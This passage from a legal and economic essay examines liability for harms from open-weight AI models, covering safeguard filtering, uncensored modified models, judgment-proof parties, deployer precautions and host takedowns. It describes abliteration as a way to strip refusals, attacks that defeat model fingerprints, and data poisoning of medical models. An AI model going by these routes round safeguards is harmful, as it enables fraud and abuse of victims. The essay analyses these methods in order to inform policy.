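Ordinary refusals, which people can remove within minutes, probably belong near the top of this table. They cost little, though, and still stop people who don't know that altered copies exist or don't trust the strangers who make them. Filtering might do better in a subject where good training data is scarce. But somebody who collected that data could reuse it on every later filtered model, so the protection might suddenly weaken for many models.

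The calculation is different for mass harm, because a single attacker can cause it. A group that wants to cause a pandemic isn't weighing the cost against a $300 profit, and a safeguard that stops 999 people out of 1,000 may fail against the only one who matters. But the damage would be so large that even a slight reduction in risk is valuable. If an attack would do $10bn of harm, a safeguard that lowers its probability by one in 100,000 is worth $100,000. That could justify filtering, but it wouldn't make an otherwise unacceptable release safe.

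The case for training safeguards into the weights is strongest when users might otherwise weaken them by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records doesn't want to weaken the safeguards and has no reason to look for a copy altered to remove them. Qi and colleagues say that a defence that survives only this kind of innocent fine-tuning would still be progress, as long as its developers don't claim that it does more.

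### What researchers and defenders lose

A developer choosing a safeguard has to account for the abilities the model loses. For TAR the loss was severe, since few people want a model that can't do school mathematics or explain microbiology. Filtering caused no measurable loss on unrelated subjects, but biologists would notice its effects. The WMDP test includes questions about viral vectors, for example, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Scientists use them to develop gene therapies, so a model without this knowledge will be less useful to a medical laboratory.

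The laboratory can recover part of the loss by giving the model the relevant papers. An attacker could do the same, but the laboratory has the advantage of already having the papers and the experts to choose them. A developer could also publish a filtered model and sell vetted researchers access to an unfiltered one on its own servers. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only for users it trusts. Either arrangement would keep the research possible, with some loss of privacy and convenience.

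If developers found a way to remove hacking skills from a model, security engineers would lose more than biologists would from the removal of rare facts about making viruses more dangerous. Far more people defend computer systems than work with dangerous viruses, and defenders need to find the same flaws that criminals do. A bank would lose the ability to test its systems with a model that runs privately on its own machines. Removing hacking skills might also prevent little harm, since GLM 5.3 is already public. Developers therefore have a much better argument for leaving in hacking knowledge than for leaving in those facts about viruses.

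### What a court could expect of a developer

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so only the developer can do it at a reasonable cost. A modifier or host would have to retrain the model from scratch to get the same result. If the model might otherwise help someone make a biological weapon, and filtering adds less than 1% to the cost of computing, a developer that didn't try it would have difficulty defending itself under the Hand formula. It could argue that filtering would have removed too much useful biology or was unproven at that scale. For some models still in use, it could add that training began before the 2025 results.

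Under the same formula, a developer has good reasons not to use TAR, because the burden includes the damage to the model and the protection is doubtful. Tamirisa and colleagues warned that developers might fall short of reasonable care if criminals could easily adapt their models to cause critical harm. But the law cannot sensibly require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. If no available safeguard works and the danger is serious, the developer is left to decide whether to release the weights.

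Courts also look at what other companies do, although a whole industry can be careless. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. The developers of six described some effort to select safer training data, often in only a few sentences. No developer mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after tampering. Some developers may have done more than they published. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public sign that developers of open-weight models thoroughly tested them with the safeguards removed.

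Casper and colleagues note that private companies have little incentive to develop stronger safeguards. Liability could provide one, but it might also encourage companies to adopt a defence that looks good in court but fails in practice. Qi and colleagues mention household safe ratings as a useful precedent. A TL-15 rating means only that the safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could describe its safeguards similarly by stating which kinds of tampering testers tried, how much they spent, and what useful abilities the model lost. An insurer or regulator could then compare models, and a hospital that wanted to fine-tune one would know whether the safeguards were likely to survive.

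## Parties the law cannot reach or who cannot pay

Someone who deliberately misuses a model could have prevented the harm more cheaply than any developer, by not misusing it, and is therefore most to blame. But a judgment against someone the court can't find, or who has no money, won't deter others from doing the same.

### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that parties who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, such as a start-up worth $1m that faces a $10m judgment, take too little care and take up risky activities too often. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on their victims.

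Suppose the malicious modifier in the $10m example owns $100,000 and there is a 1% chance that a court will impose liability. The expected penalty is 1% × $100,000, or $1,000, against a gain of $50,000. Other combinations give different results, assuming that the modifier has already spent or hidden the profit:

| Chance of liability | Modifier's assets | Expected penalty | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
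| 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | No |
| 1% | $10m | $100,000 | Yes |
| 60% | $100,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| 100% | $40,000 | $40,000 | No |

A rich modifier would drop the plan even at a 1% chance of being held liable. A modifier with $100,000 would drop it only if the chance exceeded 50%, and one with $40,000 would go ahead even if liability were certain. Larger awards would not deter someone who already stands to lose everything.

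### Who removes safeguards from open models

Most people who alter open models have ordinary reasons. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, and models further trained on large amounts of general data accounted for another 16%. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts is easy to identify and has assets to lose, so negligence law works on it much as it does on any other business.

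Other modifiers aim to remove refusals. One popular technique, abliteration, finds the pattern in a model's internal calculations that leads it to refuse and edits the weights to suppress that pattern. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A free program called Heretic can abliterate a model in as little as a few minutes.

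Three studies have tried to count all models that lack safeguards, whatever the reason. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) began with 1,218 known examples and found related models through records of the models and datasets used to build them. They classed 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored, and tests on a random sample of 84 of those found that all were. But their total overstates how many people remove safeguards. It includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has over 19 million downloads and never had safeguards to remove.

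Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 model pages from 1,303 accounts by September 2025. Twenty of these models complied with an average of 80% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 19% for unmodified models. Together, the pages had at least 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than a single popular Qwen model. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that automated systems and repeated downloads inflate the figures, while a company may download a model once and use it heavily.

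The third count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separates people who remove safeguards from people who copy the results. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on an ordinary computer. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of them published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. About 89 originals appeared each month before Heretic's release and about 338 afterwards. These numbers are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked the sorting by hand.

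Some people alter image models to reproduce a particular person's face, which can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, by the end of 2024. They had been downloaded 14.9 million times and came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. The researchers also labelled 15,349 versions of two popular image models by hand. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women. The study relied on names and descriptions and generated no pictures, so it does not show how many abusive images were made with these models.

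### Which modifiers a court could hold to account

Publishing a model that never refuses doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. Security researchers use such models, and police forces may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that AI models are tools like search engines, and objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. But someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls.

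10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 1,232 could be used for good or bad purposes. Under the reasoning in the Mexican gun case, people who post uncensored models are probably not accomplices unless they do something more, such as advertising them for fraud.

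Some of these modifiers and deployers run businesses that a victim could sue. Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access to uncensored models by the token. Lin and colleagues mention Muah.AI, a chat service that reportedly has over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. A company with paying customers has bank accounts and a reputation to protect. By contrast, Civitai users had tipped the hobbyists who made the celebrity models about $1,500 in total, so most of these hobbyists can't have been doing it for the money, and a court could not compensate many victims from their earnings.

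One of the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies belongs to a student in Cyprus. Of the student's more than 26,000 conversions, 364 are of uncensored models. A large damages award might ruin such a person and still leave the victims mostly unpaid. Gomes concludes that liability gives commercial actors a reason to behave better but does not address non-commercial misuse.

### Developers abroad and developers without money

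Foreign developers can also be beyond a court's reach. A victim suing one in New Jersey must first persuade the court there that it has power over the company. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a New Jersey worker sue there over an injury from a British company's metal-cutting machine, because the company had not aimed its business at that state. A Chinese developer that only posts weights on a public website could make a similar argument, but the argument would be harder to make for one that also sells a hosted service to American customers.

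Victims who win in court may still not be paid if the developer keeps its money in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment. Suppose victims of the $10m harm have a 10% chance of collecting from the developer. Its $2m safeguard would prevent $4m of harm but reduce the developer's expected payments by only $400,000. The developer therefore won't spend the $2m, although society would gain from the safeguard.

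The same gap exists when a developer is small. As with Ramakrishnan's $5bn company, negligence can then give the developer a reason to take care that strict liability doesn't. Shavell found this to be a general advantage of negligence. If a developer with $3m can escape liability by building the $2m safeguard, it will build it and keep the remaining $1m. But negligence has little effect on a developer with only $1m, which can't afford the safeguard.

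Few small developers can train a model near the frontier, which limits the danger that a developer will be unable to pay for the harm its weights cause. But a large company might publish its weights through a subsidiary with few assets. A legislature that relies on liability would need to stop companies from avoiding it this way, for example by making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' releases.

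### Tracing an altered model

Tracing works well when investigators have the altered model's files. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of 21 open models in all 210 pairs. Their test identified every related pair, and it still worked when one model had been extensively fine-tuned.

A victim usually has only the fraudulent email. Developers can try to make a model leave a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) found that existing watermarks did not reliably survive common changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model.

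A developer can fingerprint a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported fingerprints that survived fine-tuning. However, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) described attacks that got past all ten fingerprinting schemes tested while keeping the models useful. Fingerprints may therefore catch a company that builds on someone else's model without disclosing it, but not a criminal who expects the test.

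Even perfect tracing would identify only the original model, and so its developer, not whoever altered the model or sent the email. To identify those people, investigators need evidence linking a file to a person, such as a payment or an account record.

### Verified accounts and the loss of anonymity

Hosts could supply that link by checking the identities of people who upload models. Identification is usually optional now. Sokhansanj could not be sure who ran one well-known account, even though it shares its name with a British company. Checking uploaders would affect a few thousand of the accounts in these studies, while checking downloaders could affect millions of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. But the uploader is often not the person who commits the fraud.

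People have good reasons to stay anonymous. A security researcher may not want criminals to know who is studying them, and a dissident may need a private model because the government watches hosted ones. Hosts would also have to store identity documents that hackers could steal.

South Korea's experience suggests the benefit of identity checks may be small. From 2007, large websites there had to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The regulator found abusive comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% of the total in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of one company's websites. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012, partly because users had moved to foreign sites.

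Models can move between platforms as easily as commenters can. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms, and Weidmann is preparing to keep Heretic available if the big platforms remove abliterated models. To deter the modifier with $100,000, verification would have to raise the chance of liability from 1% to more than 50%, which seems unlikely while other sites don't verify uploaders. Requiring verification only from people who upload models of real people's faces would intrude much less on privacy and protect victims who are easy to identify.

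### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to insure against the harm their models cause, as most countries require of drivers. The insurer would then pay victims and have a reason to demand precautions. In the $10m example, cover for a developer with $1m would cost $10m without the safeguard and $6m with it, ignoring the insurer's own expenses. The developer would save $4m on insurance by spending $2m on the safeguard, just as if it were rich enough to pay for the harm itself.

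Compulsory insurance works only if insurers can tell whether safeguards work. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem*, found that it can make people less careful when insurers can't observe their care, because the insurer then pays for losses they would otherwise have paid from their own assets. For now, insurers would struggle to judge the safeguards on open-weight models, because many have failed once outsiders tested them.

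Compulsory insurance would also stop some worthwhile releases. The developer would have to pay $8m for the safeguard and the premium, and a university that gives its model away has no sales revenue to cover this, even if the model is worth $40m to the public. Malicious modifiers would not buy a policy. Compulsory insurance therefore works better for companies that sell products built on open models than for researchers or malicious modifiers.

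### Criminal penalties in the UK

Prison can deter people who have no money to lose. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything, including an AI model, that is designed to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. For England and Wales, the offence also covers acts abroad by UK nationals and UK companies. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. Only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, according to a law firm's briefing, DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

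Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone used the model to make an image. If police seize a computer while investigating something else and find such a model on it, they can charge the owner. People who possess or supply one have a defence if they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. The government's factsheet on the Act (2026) says the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

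Criminal law still depends on finding the offender, and the factsheet describes an anonymous web page with links to altered models depicting 128 named victims of abuse. Suppose the modifier in the $10m example fears prison as much as losing $500,000. A 1% chance of conviction then deters as much as a $5,000 penalty, which is five times the expected civil penalty but only a tenth of the profit.

An outright ban makes sense here because models adapted to make these images have almost no legitimate use, and the Act lets the government authorise organisations to hold them for testing. Parliament has also created separate offences for tools that fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on those offences. A similar ban on every model without refusals would affect security researchers as well as fraudsters.

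### Moving liability to a party within reach

When courts can't deter the wrongdoer, they can put pressure on somebody whose help the wrongdoer needs. The law professor Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, analysed liability for such people, for example accountants who could refuse to approve false accounts. He thought it would work under four conditions:

- Practical penalties do not deter the wrongdoers themselves.
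- The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to intervene.
- They can reliably prevent the wrong, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have.
- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Misuse of open-weight models clearly meets the first condition, but the last two are harder to meet. A fraudster whom one host turns away can use another host or run a saved copy. The developer is a gatekeeper nobody can bypass until it publishes the weights, but when it publishes them, it can't tell good users from bad.

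*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner, 2006) argues that internet service providers should be liable for harm from computer viruses. People who write viruses are often anonymous, abroad or poor, while the companies that connect them to the internet can notice suspicious traffic and cut it off. Lichtman and Posner add that even if a company could do little to prevent harm, liability would make it include the harm in its prices, so fewer people would use a dangerous service.

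One objection is that it is unfair to make a company pay for a stranger's crime because the company has money and the criminal doesn't. Goldberg and Zipursky see tort law as a way for victims to hold to account the people who wronged them, not as a tool for placing costs wherever they do most good. Strict liability for other people's crimes is open to this objection, but negligence largely avoids it because a host that ignored obvious warnings has itself done something wrong.

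How much the company should pay is a separate question. In the $10m example, once the developer has built its safeguard, a host that skips $0.3m of screening fails to prevent $0.9m of harm. Under joint and several liability, it could owe all $6m of the remaining harm. Limiting its share to $0.9m would be fairer and still make screening worthwhile, but victims would bear the other $5.1m unless somebody else paid.

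Liability can also hurt innocent users. A host that earns $5 a year from each account of a certain type but expects each to cost it $20 in damages will close them all, even if the average user values the service at $200. Lichtman and Posner acknowledged that internet companies might be too quick to drop customers for this reason. The danger is smaller under a negligence rule, because a host that has screened with reasonable care owes nothing for the customers it keeps.

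## Duties of companies that put open models to use

A company that sells a product built on an open-weight model can often prevent accidental harm more cheaply than anyone else, and victims can usually find and sue it. The company knows what the product is for, who uses it and how badly a mistake could hurt them. It also decides which data and tools to give the model. The model's developer makes none of these choices and may never hear of the product.

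### Why a financial firm may be better placed than a developer

Jack Solowey (2024) argues that users of AI tools can usually prevent securities violations more cheaply than developers can. His commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is titled *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*. It responds to a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers take reasonable steps to prevent it. A stockbroking firm already has compliance staff who know its business, while the developer of a general model would have to guard against every violation that any customer might commit. Solowey thinks that even a private investor would usually spend less on legal advice about one known activity than a developer would spend on guarding against them all. He accepts that courts might save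 effort if the developer were always liable, but thinks the incentives would be worse.

His argument is weaker for investors who don't suspect that a trade is illegal, because they won't pay for advice. It also assumes that each firm faces its own problems. Suppose a model misreads a common type of company account, and 500 firms each spend $20,000 a year catching the errors, a total of $10m a year. If the developer could correct the model for $1m, it could prevent the harm more cheaply. Deployers are therefore better placed to prevent mistakes that depend on how they use a model, while developers are better placed to prevent faults that every user would face.

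Curl and Rozenshtein would hold deployers responsible for flaws in the design of their products and for failures they could foresee.

### A deployer's precautions and what they cost

The first precaution is to check the files. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, advises companies to find out where a model came from before they use it, particularly if somebody has modified it or they got it through an intermediary. If the developer publishes a checksum, a short code computed from a file, the deployer can compute the same code for its own copy. The codes will differ if anyone has changed even one weight. This check costs almost nothing, but it can't detect flaws in the developer's original.

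The deployer should test the model on the task it will perform and the people it will serve. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes outside testing of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, from the hospital records software supplier Epic, scored 0.63 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, far below the advertised figure. Of 2,425 American hospitals that used predictive models, only 61% checked the models' accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. Results can also differ between groups of patients. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that KATE, a system that sorts patients by urgency, was accurate for 78.5% of adults but only 67.1% of children. A children's hospital would want to know about this difference before buying the system, and the developer's overall score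 would not show it.

The cost of filtering inputs and outputs depends heavily on the filter's design. *PGuard* (2026) tested a filter built into the model it protects and found that it added 3.6% to the cost of handling text. Running a second large model as a filter raised the total cost to as much as 2.7 times the original. A deployer that spends $10,000 a month to run its model would pay an extra $360 a month for the first filter and up to $17,000 for the second.

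The delay that filters add varies just as much. The filter in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) typically took 19 to 25 milliseconds per check, which users won't notice. *NeuroFilter* (2026) measured an average of 2.82 seconds per query for a set of always-on filters in an insurance test. It proposes a faster method that looks for warning signs in the model's internal calculations. A deployer that holds the weights can use this method, but a customer of a closed model generally can't.

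In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), checking requests before they reached the model substantially reduced the share of harmful requests it answered, though the size of the reduction depended on the test set. Among set-ups that refused harmless requests equally often, adding a review of selected answers reduced that share little further. If other products show the same pattern, a court might find a deployer careless for having no filter, but not for checking only requests.

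Filters that look for malicious requests do little to prevent accidental harm. A patient's question about how many tablets to take isn't suspicious, so the filter will let it through even if the model then gives a dangerous answer.

Limiting what the model can do is often cheaper and more reliable. Some products use a model as an agent, which carries out tasks by itself using tools such as email or a database. The deployer can let an agent read customer records but not delete them, or make payments only up to $100. These limits work whether a mistake comes from poor training, a confusing instruction or a hidden fault. However, they usually also reduce how much useful work the agent can do.

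The deployer can require a person's approval for riskier actions. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, doubt that people can supervise AI systems well. The systems may produce too many answers for anyone to check, experts' time is expensive, and rare mistakes are hard to detect in a sample. A deployer can reduce these problems by requiring approval only for the actions that could do the most damage.

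Suppose a model proposes 200 actions a day, 250 days a year, and each review costs $1. Ten of the daily actions account for $90,000 of the $100,000 of harm expected each year, and reviewers catch 80% of mistakes. Reviewing those ten costs $2,500 a year and prevents $72,000 of harm. Reviewing the other 190 would cost $47,500 and prevent only $8,000 of harm. Reviewing all 200 might also make the important reviews worse, since people who approve that many actions a day tend to stop reading them.

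The deployer should also log what users asked, what the model answered and which version was running. Logs help it notice repeated errors, and they help a court work out what went wrong. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that it can be hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from an AI tool, the way a doctor used it, or both. But as with a developer's safety tests, the victim's lawyers can use the logs against the company that kept them, so some deployers may prefer to keep none unless the law requires it.

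Finally, the deployer needs a way to return to an earlier version if an update causes trouble. Open weights make this easy because the deployer can keep the old files, whereas the provider of a closed model can withdraw an old version. But a deployer that runs its own copy has to install corrections itself. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) describes *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, a negligence case over a hospital's alleged failure to update the software on a surgical microscope. A company that ignored a published correction to its model could face a similar claim.

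### Wrong dosing advice at a clinic

Suppose a small clinic runs a medical chatbot on its own server. A developer published the original open-weight model, and a start-up fine-tuned it on medical texts and published the version the clinic uses. The chatbot tells a patient with kidney disease to take the full adult dose of a drug that her kidneys can't clear. She follows the advice and ends up in hospital.

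| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the original model performed on general tests | Publish results for medical questions and warn people not to rely on the model for doses |
| Start-up (modifier) | What its medical texts covered, and that people would use the model in medicine | Add material on kidney disease, retest the model and publish its weaknesses |
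| Clinic | That some patients had kidney disease and would act on the answers | Test the chatbot with a pharmacist's questions, check doses against a database, or limit it to booking appointments |

The clinic could probably have prevented the harm most cheaply. It could have kept the chatbot from giving dosing advice at almost no cost, and only the clinic knew that the advice would go straight to patients. The start-up shares the blame if its fine-tuning introduced the error, or if it promoted the model for dosing without testing it. The developer has the best defence, unless it knew that the model often got doses wrong and did not say so.

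If the start-up had sold the clinic a finished chatbot, it would have had more control over the product and more responsibility for it. Stanford HAI's brief gives the example of *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which a court upheld a claim against the maker of drug-management software. The program's confusing design had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, partly because medical AI performs very differently from place to place and somebody has to adapt and monitor it locally. Their proposal requires that the hospital have the information it needs to do this. If a developer keeps that information secret, they would shift liability to the developer. Curl and Rozenshtein quote them as saying that neither party is precisely in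 position to be the cheapest avoider.

Publishing a model's weights does not satisfy this condition. The clinic can inspect every weight and still not know whether the training data covered kidney disease. A small clinic also couldn't read trillions of words of training data, even if the developer released it. It could use simpler information, such as test results on dosing questions and a list of known weaknesses. A developer that has this information and withholds it should bear more of the loss.

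Sundholm (2025) prefers common enterprise liability, which would hold the companies behind an opaque medical AI system jointly responsible, so an injured patient would not have to prove which of them caused the injury. This approach fits open-weight models awkwardly, because the developer, the start-up and the clinic may never have dealt with one another. Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, objects more broadly that proposals for strict enterprise liability stretch tort law beyond its proper limits. This objection applies less to Price and Cohen's proposal, because it still requires somebody to have been negligent.

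### A fault hidden in the original weights

The clinic has a better defence if the fault was already in the original model and ordinary tests would have missed it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) examined how someone could cause such a fault by planting false medical claims in web pages that developers use for training. The hospital system NYU Langone reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

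Somebody can also tamper with a finished model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* changed 1.1% of a model's weights to plant incorrect biomedical facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. The start-up could detect such tampering by checking its copy against the developer's checksum. The clinic could check its copy only against the start-up's version, because fine-tuning also changes the weights. A checksum would not reveal false claims that were in the training data.

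If the hidden fault affects one dosing question in 1,000, a clinic that tries 200 random questions has an 82% chance of missing it. The clinic would need to try about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist would spend 100 hours marking them, and 1,000 clinics would spend 100,000 hours looking for the same fault. The developer could search for it once, and only the developer could have screened the original training data. A developer that skipped reasonable screening should bear much of the loss.

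That doesn't excuse the clinic from checking the answers, since a wrong dose is dangerous whatever its cause. The data-poisoning study also tested checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, this check could catch about nine-tenths of the harmful content. If such a check was affordable and the clinic ran a dosing chatbot without one, a court could reasonably find both the clinic and the developer careless. If both took reasonable care and still missed the fault, negligence law would leave the loss with the patient.

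### Small deployers, missing indemnities and insurance

Kretschmer and colleagues argue that liability for harm from an open model should fall first on the deployer that adapts it for a particular purpose. But they warn that the last company to deal with the user may lack the knowledge or technical ability to correct a fault. This is a serious problem for small deployers. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas test their models less often than well-resourced ones. Liability might persuade some of these less-resourced hospitals to test more, but others would stop using AI that helps their patients.

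Providers of hosted AI services often indemnify their customers, meaning they promise to cover certain losses. Cooley warns that a company that runs an open-weight model itself may have no indemnity, including for harmful or inaccurate answers. A small deployer could instead pay a larger cloud company to run the model. It may then get contractual protection and established security, but it gives up some privacy.

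The lack of an indemnity does at least give the deployer more reason to prevent mistakes, provided that it can afford the precautions.

Insurance may not cover the shortfall, because some insurers exclude losses caused by AI. If the clinic has $200,000, no insurance and no indemnity, a patient with a $1m loss will not be compensated for most of it. The clinic also will not have an insurer that might have insisted on a dosing check before covering the chatbot.

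### When to regulate companies that modify models

A legislature could set rules for these companies instead of waiting for lawsuits. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers companies and individuals who fine-tune or otherwise modify somebody else's model. Its definition of downstream developers includes the start-up in the clinic example and deployers that turn a model into an agent by adding software around it, but not those who use a model as it is.

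Williams and colleagues cite research in which most techniques for improving a finished model helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. However, as of March 2025 they had found few verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

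Williams and colleagues compare three ways a government could address the risk from modified models. It could regulate modifiers directly, but there are thousands of them, and the paperwork would be hardest on small firms. It could require the original developers to reduce the risk from modifications, or it could rely on tort law and voluntary guidance. The researchers recommend starting with guidance and including modification risks in any rules for developers. They would regulate modifiers later, if harm from modified models continued.

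Even then, the rules would apply only to people who modify a model that is already subject to regulation. The modifier would also have to meet one of two further conditions:

- It knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards.
- It had another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer.

These modifiers would have to register with a regulator and show either that they had not increased the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with that risk. The government could exempt them if the model's developer had shown that the model posed no unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

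This plan exempts most businesses from the rules, but it depends heavily on the original developer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the duties they discuss for developers, such as monitoring modifications and cutting off access, would be impractical for open models. Governments may therefore need to regulate modifiers of open-weight models sooner than modifiers of closed ones. If the original model was too weak to fall under the rules, the clinic's patient would still depend mainly on negligence law and medical regulation for protection.

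Registration and duties on deployers would not stop a fraudster who runs an altered model at home, because the fraudster would not register and nobody else deploys the model for them.

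## Hosts, cloud providers and defenders of likely targets

A fraudster who alters a model at home still has to download it from somewhere, may need to rent computers to run it, and has to get past a bank's defences. The host, the cloud provider and the bank did not make or misuse the model, but they can still act after the developer has lost control of it. They can prevent less harm if the fraudster can easily avoid them.

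### What a host can do

A host can cheaply scan uploaded models for hidden code. Some model formats can carry code that runs when somebody opens the file, which lets an attacker infect other people's computers. The security firm Protect AI scans uploads for Hugging Face, and by April 2025 it had found unsafe or suspicious files in about 51,700 models. These scans protect the people who download a model, but not the people they might use it against. The scans also can't detect that a model never refuses harmful requests. To find that out, the host has to run the model and ask it harmful questions, or rely on the uploader to describe it honestly.

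A host can also gate a model by requiring people to log in, share their contact details and sometimes wait for approval before they download it. Hugging Face lets the uploader decide whether to do this. Gating delays an honest user by a few minutes and gives investigators a record, but one approved person can post a copy elsewhere.

The strongest step a host can take is to remove a model. In June 2022 Hugging Face first restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board, but by then people already had copies.

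A host is much more likely to stop a model from spreading if it removes the model quickly. Suppose one in 1,000 people who download a model will repost it if the host takes it down. If the host removes the model after 100 downloads, there is a 90% chance that nobody will repost it. After 5,000 downloads, the chance is below 1%.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, where Hawkins and colleagues counted about 34,000 image models tagged "Celebrity", for a time encouraged people to make such models. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a feature that let users offer bounties for models of particular people, paid in a virtual currency that users could buy with real money. Many of the bounties were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one was for a private person.

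Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai first stopped people from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It then lost its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May 2025. On 22 May, Civitai announced in a *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person. It said the specialist payment firms it was talking to required this, and it also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

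Users had already begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they reposted more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Others moved their models to the site Tensor.Art, which announced its own limits that July, also because of payment companies.

If the count of 34,000 is close to the number of models Civitai removed, the archive on Hugging Face preserved about one in seven. People probably saved the popular models first, so those models may account for a much larger share of use. But casual users who could once search Civitai for a name now have to know where to look. Measuring how much abuse the ban prevented would require counting the images people made before and after it, rather than the models that survived.

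### Who can prevent sexual images made without consent

A man who wants to generate sexual images of a colleague needs a general image model, a way to reproduce her face, and either a computer that can run them or an app that runs them for him.

| Party | What it could do | Why this may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Leave sexual images out of the training data | Others can fine-tune the model on such images |
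| Host | Remove models of people who have not agreed to them | Copies survive on other sites |
| App maker | Refuse to make sexual images from photographs of real people | He can run the model without an app |
| Payment company | Refuse to serve sites that sell such images | Some sites and models are free |
| User | Not make the images | He may expect nobody to find out |

The user could prevent the harm at no cost by not making the image, and unlike many fraudsters he may be easy to identify, because the victim often knows who had her photographs. If he used an app, its maker is the best of the other parties to hold liable. It receives the photograph and the request together, so it knows more than anyone else in the chain except the user. If it refuses, it loses only the fee for the image, and a business that exists to undress strangers should lose that income.

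Payment companies know much less about any one image, but they can put pressure on many apps and hosts at once. Civitai's change of policy shows how strong that pressure is. Payment companies' choices can also be erratic. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe was serving sites that produced such images while refusing to do business with people who worked lawfully in the adult industry.

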